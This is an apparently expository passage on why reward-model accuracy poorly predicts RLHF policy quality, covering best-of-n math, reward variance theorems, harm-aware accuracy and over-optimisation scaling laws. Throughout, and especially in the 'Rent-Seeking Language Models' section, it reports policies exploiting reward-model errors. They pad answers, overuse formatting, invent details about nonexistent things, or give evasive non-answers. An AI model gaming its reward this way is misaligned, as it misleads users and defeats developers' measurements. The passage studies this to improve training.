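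The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. After scaling both to a variance of 1, one can write the score difference as $\rho D + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$, where $D$ is the true difference and $E$ is independent noise. Now treat $D$ and $E$ as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The true difference changes sign along one line through the origin and the score difference along another, and the angle between these lines is arccos ρ. The signs differ only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together take up a share of arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle. This gives

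$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 75% means that arcsin ρ is π/4, so ρ² is 0.5 and the noise has the same variance as the true reward.

ρ² also shows how much of an apparent improvement is real. Among responses with a score of $c$, the average true reward is ρ²$c$, because high scores come partly from lucky noise. Wen and colleagues identify this as the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

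For best-of-n, the formula also gives the normalised drop ratio. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r/\rho$, so the highest of n scores averages $m_n\sigma_r/\rho$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. Multiplying by ρ² gives an average true reward of $\rho\, m_n\sigma_r$. Selecting by the true reward would give $m_n\sigma_r$, so the ratio is ρ for any n.

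| Accuracy (%) | Share of the possible best-of-n gain, ρ | True reward per unit of score, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If real reward models behaved like this, a more accurate reward model would always produce a better result, and τ would be 1 apart from sampling error. More optimisation would also never lower the true reward, because a higher score would always mean a higher average true reward.

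Real reward models contradict both predictions. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results, several combinations of candidate and reference model were far from the expected curve. When the reference was the model trained on unaltered labels, the true reward hardly fell as optimisation increased. When the reference was a model trained with 15% of the labels reversed, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every candidate, including some about as accurate as candidates in the first case.

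Accuracy can depart from the curve when the test pairs are easier or harder than the choices the reward model will face. Suppose the noise and the true reward have equal variance, so accuracy on random pairs of the policy's responses is 75%. On a benchmark whose responses have true rewards spread twice as widely, the same reward model is 85% accurate, but it is no better at choosing among the policy's responses.

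A reward model's mistakes may also depend on the response. If the model overrates long answers, for instance, its errors all push the policy toward longer answers instead of averaging out.

Finally, some mistakes may be rare but very large. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but gets an enormous score from the reward model. Such responses appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so they can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the chance of drawing at least one is 6% with 64 samples and 72% with 1,280. Best-of-n returns such a response whenever one appears, so the harm grows with the amount of optimisation even though the accuracy score stays the same.

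### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the data distribution, the distribution of prompts and responses that the training and test data come from. They measure the policy by its regret, the true reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy.

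If the data distribution gives every possible response some probability, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But the less probable the rarest response is, the smaller the error has to be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, and the error would have to be too small for any test to establish.

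The second result is that, for any error limit above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model within that limit to produce a policy with high regret. This happens when a bad policy's responses have a total probability in the data below the limit. The proof starts with a perfect reward model and raises only the rewards of those responses to the maximum. The average error stays below the limit because the data rarely contain them, but the bad policy now earns the maximum reward.

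A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for penalised training, provided that each prompt has a bad response with a low enough probability under the starting policy. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others. With β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and writes it 99.8% of the time. A test with 2,000 pairs of the SFT model's responses would have only a 0.4% chance of including it.

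These theorems show that such reward models exist, but not that training often produces them. They also concern policies that fully maximise the learned reward, while real training stops earlier. In policy-gradient training, the policy has to write a response before the reward model can score it. Wu and colleagues' PPO runs for summarisation lasted 3,000 steps with batches of 32, or about 96,000 responses, so a one-in-a-million response would probably never have appeared.

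Shang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified policy. If the reward model is wrong only about responses that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce at the start, training for a limited time gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward. The longer the training lasts, the less likely those responses must be. Mistakes about a common feature, such as length, are more dangerous than mistakes about one strange response, because the policy produces responses with that feature from the first step.

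## How the spread of scores and the starting policy affect training

Accuracy and best-of-n sampling depend only on the order of the rewards, but policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give such similar rewards to the responses a policy usually writes that training barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues proved this in 2025 and tested it on small language models.

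### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses that a given policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. Responses that the policy almost never writes hardly affect it, so the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another.

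Suppose a policy can write three responses, A, B and C, each a third of the time, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The policy stores one number per response, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When training maximises the expected reward, the logit of each response changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

A response therefore becomes more likely relative to the others if its reward is well above average, and does so faster if the policy already produces it often. The table compares three reward models. Its last column shows how fast the policy's average true reward rises at the start of training.

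| Reward model | Rewards for A, B, C | Accuracy | Reward variance | Rates of change of the logits | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1, 0, −1 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 0.22 |
| Compressed | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 100% | 0.00007 | 0.0033, 0, −0.0033 | 0.0022 |
| Wrong about B and C | 1, −1, 0 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.11 |

The compressed reward model makes no ranking mistakes, but training with it raises the true reward only a fiftieth as fast as training with the reward model that confuses B and C.

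In this example, a developer could multiply the compressed rewards by 100. But a single multiplier doesn't help when the gaps between rewards are small on some prompts and large on others, or small among the responses the policy writes and large elsewhere. GRPO in its usual form rescales the rewards separately for each prompt, which would undo the compression here. It would also magnify meaningless differences on prompts where the reward model can barely distinguish the responses.

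### Theorems on training time

The main theorem of Razin and colleagues sets a minimum on how long training must take:

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \overline{\mathrm{Var}}^{\,-1/3}$$

Here $t$ is the time until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by some chosen amount, and $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on the chosen amount, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how much the network's logits change when its parameters change. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training, with or without a KL penalty.

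If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. Dividing every reward by 1,000 reduces the variance by a factor of a million, so the minimum time rises a hundredfold. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every possible response, the minimum time rises faster, in inverse proportion to the standard deviation. A high variance lowers this minimum but does not guarantee fast learning, because the theorem gives no upper limit on the time.

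Earlier work showed that the gradient vanishes when the reward variance is low. But a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly during training. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. One gap remains, because the network's sensitivity to its parameters can change during training and might offset a low variance. Razin and colleagues argue from their experiments that no such offset occurs in practice.

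A further theorem shows that, whatever responses the simplified policy favours at the start, one perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement take arbitrarily long, while another that is almost completely inaccurate improves the policy quickly. The inaccurate model gives one very good response by far the highest reward and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would order only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but training would still make the good response more likely. The time this takes is at most roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the response's starting probability, so the theorem guarantees quick improvement only if the policy already writes that response fairly often.

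Nobody would train either of these reward models. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so reward models of equal accuracy can be fast or slow to learn from. The theorem does not show how often the more accurate of two ordinary reward models is slower to learn from.

The last theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose P and Q are both excellent responses. One reward model gives P a reward of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for Q. A policy that writes P 30% of the time and Q once in 10,000 times has a reward variance of 0.84 under the first reward model and 0.0004 under the second, so it will learn quickly from the first and very slowly from the second. A policy that often writes Q and rarely P would need the second reward model, even if both policies start with the same average true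 reward, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for both.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the reference reward, and Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with responses from various language models. They used ArmoRM to label the better response in each pair. The share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy instead of UltraFeedback ranged from 100% to 0% across the five models.

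They made a sixth reward model from ArmoRM itself by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This leaves the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged, so the new model's accuracy is 100%. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale and used RLOO to train the policy three times with each.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses (%) |
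|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (the reference reward) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After the rescaling, every reward model's scores have an overall variance of 1, so the reward variance is roughly the fraction of the overall variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this fraction is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which give the policy no information about which response to prefer.

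The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed ArmoRM than with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the reference reward was less effective than training on one of the learned reward models.

After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, which makes sense because a policy needs a reward that is easy to learn from and correct.

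These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to illustrate their argument. The rank correlation between variance and true gain is 0.71, which two unrelated rankings of six items would reach about 7% of the time. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses also rank the five trained reward models in the same order. Only the artificial model breaks this pattern, so the other five cannot show whether the policy improved because of larger gaps between scores or better judgements.

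The first epoch is also very early in training. In the software the researchers used, a full pass over the 8,284 training prompts took two epochs, so the first epoch covered only about half of them.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each measure with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

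| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different SFT data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different reference reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

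The correlation of 0.83 is by far the highest for variance, which on its own was a fairly weak guide in the other four experiments. In the version with different SFT data, the five trained reward models had almost the same variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, and this narrow range probably lowered the correlation. The version with different rescaling divided each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt, which gave all the models the same average variance and so removed much of the difference that the theorem is about. The combined measure had the highest correlation in every experiment.

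### Speed and safety

When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than with the reference reward, and it could fall as the policy exploited the reward models' errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance therefore mainly speeds up training, and high accuracy remains valuable, especially in long training runs.

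The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter for best-of-n, so the compressed ArmoRM would work as well as the original, and no other reward model could do better.

A reward model that works well with best-of-n can therefore still fail in policy-gradient training, and slow learning is only one possible reason. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly under best-of-n with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. Under PPO, the policy learned to exploit the mistakes of two of them, so its true quality soon declined.

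How to train a reward model with a higher variance is still an open question. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern. They warn that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may consist mostly of noise, which the multiplication would amplify. They suggest instead training reward models to leave a larger margin between the scores of better and worse responses.

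*ReDit* (2025) added random noise to rewards that can take only a few values, such as right or wrong, and reported faster learning and better results. The paper cites the variance theorem in support, but noise that is independent of the response does not change the average reward of any response. Such noise can't create the separation between good and bad responses that the theorem concerns, so the improvement probably has another explanation.

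### Different policies, different best reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with each of four public reward models, using RLOO. The table shows the gain in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM and averaged over three runs. The percentages are the reward models' scores on the original RewardBench, and bold marks the best reward model for each policy.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4%) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5%) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4%) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9%) |
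|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | **0.176** | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | **0.167** |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | **0.320** | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | **0.124** |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | **0.272** |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | **0.099** |

Three of the four reward models were best for at least one policy. Some differences are too small to be meaningful, such as those in the last row, where the standard deviation between runs was about as large as the differences themselves. Others are clear. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was well ahead for the 1B Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, but third for Pythia-2.8B.

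A developer who picked the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would still have done fairly well here. That model was the best choice for four of the six policies, and the lowest-scoring one was never the best. The top-scoring model did worst with Pythia-1B, where it missed 16% of the possible gain. When the researchers trained that policy with GRPO instead, the same reward model produced a gain of only 0.067, about half of the 0.131 achieved with GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

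The results also show that high reward variance does not help without accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all six policies, and the reward it assigned rose the most in training, as the theory predicts. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it produced the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six.

### When a mediocre response blocks a better one

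A year later, Shang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, examined how a reward model's individual mistakes affect training. They call a mistake harmful if it slows or reverses the rise in true reward, benign if it has almost no effect, and beneficial if it speeds up the rise. The most common harmful mistake is scoring a bad response too high. Mistakes about very rare responses are mostly benign, as are wrong scores that stay below the policy's average reward.

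In the earlier simulation, scoring a mediocre response as bad was a beneficial error because it sped up training. The formula for the logits explains why. In one version of the simulation, the policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the excellent response, a 50% chance of writing the mediocre one, and a 45% chance of writing one of three bad ones. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on rewards that wrongly treat the mediocre response as bad.

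| | Excellent | Mediocre | Each bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Rate of change of the logit | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Incorrect reward | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rate of change of the logit | 0.095 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

The average true reward at the start is zero. The excellent response is further above this average than the mediocre one, but the policy writes the mediocre one ten times as often, so the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast and the excellent response becomes less likely at first. If the policy comes to write the mediocre response 98% of the time, the excellent one 1% and the bad ones 1%, its average reward is 0.78, and the logit of the excellent response rises at less than a twentieth of its original rate. The policy eventually switches to the excellent response, but only after a long delay.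 With the incorrect rewards, only the excellent response's logit rises, so the policy moves towards it from the start.

Reward variance at the start of training would not have predicted this. It is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the incorrect ones, yet the policy learns more slowly from the true rewards. Learning slows later, when the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre response and the variance under the true rewards falls to about 0.03. A developer who chose between the rewards by measuring variance only before training would have picked the slower ones.

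Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough. If its starting probability is p, the time needed grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with the true rewards and at most as fast as $p^{-1}$ with the incorrect ones. Ignoring constants, the ratio of these bounds is about 3 when p is one in a million, so the proof alone does not establish that the delay is large in practice.

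The proof also assumes that raising the logit of one response has no direct effect on the logits of the others. But in a language model, making one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely. If the excellent response resembles the mediocre one, learning the mediocre one may be a useful step towards the excellent one, and giving the mediocre one a low reward could do harm. If training pushes the two in opposite directions, the delay is even longer than in the simple case the proof covers.

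An experiment suggests that such traps occur in real language models. Shang and colleagues added two instructions to each prompt, such as to start with a verb or to include exactly 13 numbers, and trained Qwen3-1.7B using rewards from a program that checked whether it followed them. One version of the reward gave the policy half a point for each instruction it followed, and the other gave it a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could result in the policy learning only that one, whereas it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward.

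The stricter reward succeeded in only about half of the runs, however. In the others, the policy learned neither instruction because it rarely produced a fully correct response to learn from. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked well even though one instruction was much easier than the other.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy is the modified measure by Shang and colleagues that excuses some harmless mistakes. For a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, it counts the pair as correct if

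$$r(x, y^-) < \max\big\{r(x, y^+),\; \bar r(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is again the policy's average reward on the prompt, estimated from ten of its responses. Suppose the average is 0.6, and the reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.4. This is a mistake under ordinary accuracy, but harm-aware accuracy excuses it. If the worse response had received 0.7, both measures would count a mistake.

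Harm-aware accuracy is specific to a policy, so a developer has to sample and score responses from each one. This takes far less compute than a training run. The measure may be misleadingly high for a reward model that overrates the policy's own writing, because a higher $\bar r(x)$ means fewer of the model's mistakes count.

The researchers tested the measure on 13 public reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four policies. They trained each policy with each reward model on UltraFeedback prompts using RLOO, with ArmoRM as the reference reward, and measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The table shows Spearman correlations with the gain in true reward. It also shows the selection loss from choosing the reward model with the highest score, as a percentage of the best possible gain. These figures are recalculated from the published results for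 each reward model.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary (%) | Loss, harm-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3 | 3 |

For both Llama policies, the best of the 13 reward models had the highest harm-aware accuracy but not the highest ordinary accuracy. Using harm-aware accuracy made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because a base model's own responses score so low that almost every response in the test set scores above their average. The harm-aware correction then discounts hardly any mistakes. For the OLMo policy, both measures ranked the reward models slightly worse than chance, and the reward model chosen by harm-aware accuracy was worse than the one chosen by ordinary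 accuracy.

Results were similar with a different set of prompts, a different reference reward, and a GPT model as the judge. Another version gave more weight to responses the policy was likely to write, but it was not consistently better. This is a little surprising, since mistakes about unlikely responses should matter less.

The largest failure occurred when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained with the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward. The true reward fell by 1.945, and the GPT judge preferred the trained policy's response to the original policy's only 0.9% of the time. Neither accuracy measure predicted this failure. The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy for the Llama policy was 85.0%, well within the range of the others. The same reward model was the best one for the OLMo policy, with a gain of 0.281.

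Accuracy was a much worse predictor of the policies' gains when the test pairs came from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. The correlation was negative even after the researchers relabelled the pairs with ArmoRM so that the benchmark and the evaluation used the same standard. The most accurate reward model on those pairs gave the OLMo policy the smallest gain of all 13. According to Shang and colleagues, two likely obstacles to a better measure are that benchmarks often lack the prompts and responses that matter in training, and that rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward.

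### Possible effects on cross-language transfer

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a German reward model could have ranked all the Turkish summaries of an article roughly correctly but given them nearly the same score. Best-of-64 would then still work well, but PPO would make slow progress. Differences in the spread of scores could therefore help explain why the Vietnamese reward model was last under best-of-64 but first under PPO.

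Some of the PPO results fit this idea. The Russian policies barely changed, even though the same SFT model gained the most under best-of-64. Its summaries must therefore have varied in quality, and the reward models must have generally scored the better ones higher. Small gaps between the scores would explain both results, but so would an unsuitable learning rate.

The starting policy could matter too. The six SFT models learned from different example summaries, so they probably tend to write different kinds of summaries. A reward model that gives a fairly high score to a mediocre kind of summary could limit the improvement of a policy that often writes such summaries, but have little effect on one that rarely does. The best source language would then depend on the target policy as well as on the reward model.

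The closest available measurement is in *CroCo*, which used an English-trained reward model to score two policies' responses in several languages. For each policy, the mean and standard deviation of the scores were similar across languages, which suggests that a strong recent reward model's scores do not generally become less spread out outside English. But the paper pools all the scores in each language, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. It also covers only one reward model and does not relate the spread to how much the policies improved.

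No study appears to have compared the reward variance of reward models from different source languages with the policies they produce. This would take little extra computation, because best-of-64 already involves scoring 64 responses to every prompt. A researcher could calculate the variance of those scores for each of the 36 combinations of reward model and policy, and check whether it predicts the win rates under PPO better than accuracy does.

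## How policies exploit a reward model's mistakes

Optimisation trains a policy to produce more of the responses that earn a high reward, including those that the reward model overrates. If developers optimise far enough, the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a policy can write only three responses to a prompt. It writes the first and second 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an accidental cue, such as a stock phrase, that only the third response contains. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest reward.

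The table shows the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective as the developer lowers the penalty coefficient β. The last column is the reward model's accuracy on pairs of different responses from that policy.

| Policy | Share of the worst response (%) | Average reward | Average true quality | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92 |
| β = 0.2 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 81 |
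| β = 0.1 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56 |
| β = 0.05 | 23 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8 |
| β = 0.02 | 86 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0 |

At first the policy improves, because it stops writing the mediocre response faster than it starts writing the bad one. True quality then falls below where it started, but the reward doesn't reflect the decline. Although the reward model hasn't changed, its accuracy on the policy's responses drops from 92% to zero, because the policy now writes mostly the response that the reward model gets wrong. Testing the reward model again on the original data would still give 92%.

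Real reward models commonly use length as an accidental cue for quality. Suppose that longer answers in the training data were usually better because their writers had more to say. A reward model that just gave longer answers higher scores would rank most validation pairs correctly. While the policy is being trained, it sometimes pads an answer, the padded answer earns an above-average reward, and the update makes padding more likely. The next batch contains more padded answers, some of them longer still. Eventually the length of the policy's answers has little to do with their quality, but the reward model still gives longer ones higher scores.

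Only some mistakes have this effect. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, overestimating every score by the same amount does no harm under best-of-n. Independent random noise, as in the model discussed earlier, only wastes some of the optimisation. The dangerous mistakes are those correlated with something the policy can produce more of.

### The over-optimisation curve

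Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have been too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference reward. They used its labels on 90,000 pairs of responses to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised GPT-3 policies against these models with best-of-n and with PPO.

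The reference reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, these formulas fit the change in the reference reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. Under best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

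Policies optimised against larger reward models generally reached higher peaks and declined more slowly, and more reward model training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. The researchers also hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. Their reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so validation loss may be more informative when reward models are otherwise similar.

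Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. A later study did, using a 70-billion-parameter reference reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the largest possible gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further brings no more true reward, however the developer uses the comparisons. More data raises this limit slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the possible gain by only about 12%.

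In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000 and n went up to 8,192. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward without label errors, and about 95% to 96% with them. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, and did not train any policies.

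### Equal accuracy, different faults

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) trained policies with two reward models of equal accuracy. One reward model was trained from Qwen3 and the other from Llama 3.2, on preference pairs from the same pool. The Qwen model learned faster, so the researchers gave it only 3,000 pairs and the Llama model 20,000, which brought both to 79.8% accuracy. They used each reward model to train a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy with RLOO, and averaged two larger reward models to get the reference reward.

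They put all the scores on one scale and measured how much of the reward gain had no matching gain in the reference reward. For the Qwen policy, this share was 41% with the Qwen reward model and 43% with the Llama one. For the Llama policy, it was 61% and 66%. The two equally accurate reward models were therefore about equally exploitable, and the policy mattered more. This fits Gao and colleagues' guess, although two reward models are a very small sample.

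The reference reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their PPO runs. When Gao and colleagues did include a penalty, it worked like stopping training early, keeping the policy closer to the SFT model without raising the reference reward at a given divergence.

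The trained policies behaved very differently, though the amount of exploitation was similar. The researchers asked them 300 factual questions and roughly 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. An honest response to a question in the second set would be that the model can't verify the item. The figures are percentages.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
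|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT model) | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen | Llama | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama | None (SFT model) | 35 | 21 | 95 |
| Llama | Qwen | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama | Llama | 2 | 98 | 30 |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher rewards to confident, specific statements, so its policies made things up. The Llama model gave higher rewards to responses that seemed diligent, so its policies mostly explained how to look up the answer without giving it. A developer might tolerate one of these faults and not the other, but an accuracy of 79.8% doesn't indicate which to expect.

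Some of the reward models' mistakes had no such effect. When a question suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave about the same reward to responses that accepted the suggestion as to responses that didn't, although the reference reward for accepting it was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training did not make the policies more likely to agree with wrong suggestions, because a mistake changes a policy's behaviour only when the reward model gives the worse response a higher reward. Accuracy doesn't distinguish mistakes of that kind from those where both responses get about the same reward.

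Testing on the SFT model's responses could also have missed part of the problem. To find out what earned undeserved reward, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the responses, such as formatting or disclaimers, and scored them again. For the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen reward model, formatting contributed nothing to the undeserved gain early in training but accounted for 35% of it by the end. Best-of-256 sampling from the SFT model showed no such effect, so the policy had to learn the kind of formatting that this reward model overrates.

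### Why a reward model from another language sometimes wins

Wu and colleagues suggest that exploitation also explains why, in 17 of their 30 cross-language combinations, a reward model trained in another language beat the one trained in the policy's own. Suppose a Turkish reward model wrongly favours certain Turkish words because they were common in highly rated summaries. A Turkish policy can exploit that mistake by writing more of those words, but a German policy can't because it almost never writes them.

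This applies only to cues tied to one language. A policy can exploit a preference about length in any language. In dialogue, the reward models agreed with a rule based purely on length on 72.6% of comparisons, while two unrelated judges of the same accuracy would have agreed on 56.6%.

Wu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all of them weak.

Reward models from other languages win much less often when the judge is the reward model trained in the policy's language than when it is PaLM-2-L or GPT-4. Wu and colleagues suggest that the target-language reward model overrates summaries containing particular words. But its selections would win by its own scores even without that bias, because under best-of-64 it selects the summary it scores highest from the same 64 that the other reward models choose from.

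A reward model trained on ratings translated into the policy's language did slightly worse than one trained on the original ratings. Both learn from the same judgements, but only the translated one shares the policy's language and so might favour words that the policy can exploit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors could also explain the difference. Machine translation also has its own typical vocabulary, which may differ from the policy's.

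A bag-of-words model ignores word order and predicts a score by adding up a weight for each word in the text. Wu and colleagues fitted such models to the reward models' scores for the validation summaries. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.65) when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The reward models therefore depended on individual words nearly as much in other languages, and the paper gives no margin of error for the two-point difference. This dependence is not necessarily a fault, because a reward model that works well in a language should give lower scores for words that really do mark a bad summary.

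The 17 wins may need no special explanation. Suppose some reward models are better than others, in the same order for every policy. If the English reward model is better than the Turkish one, it wins on both the Turkish and the English policy, but only the first is a win for a foreign reward model. Each pair of languages then produces exactly one such win, which makes 15 in 30 combinations. Wu and colleagues found 17 with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 16 with GPT-4.

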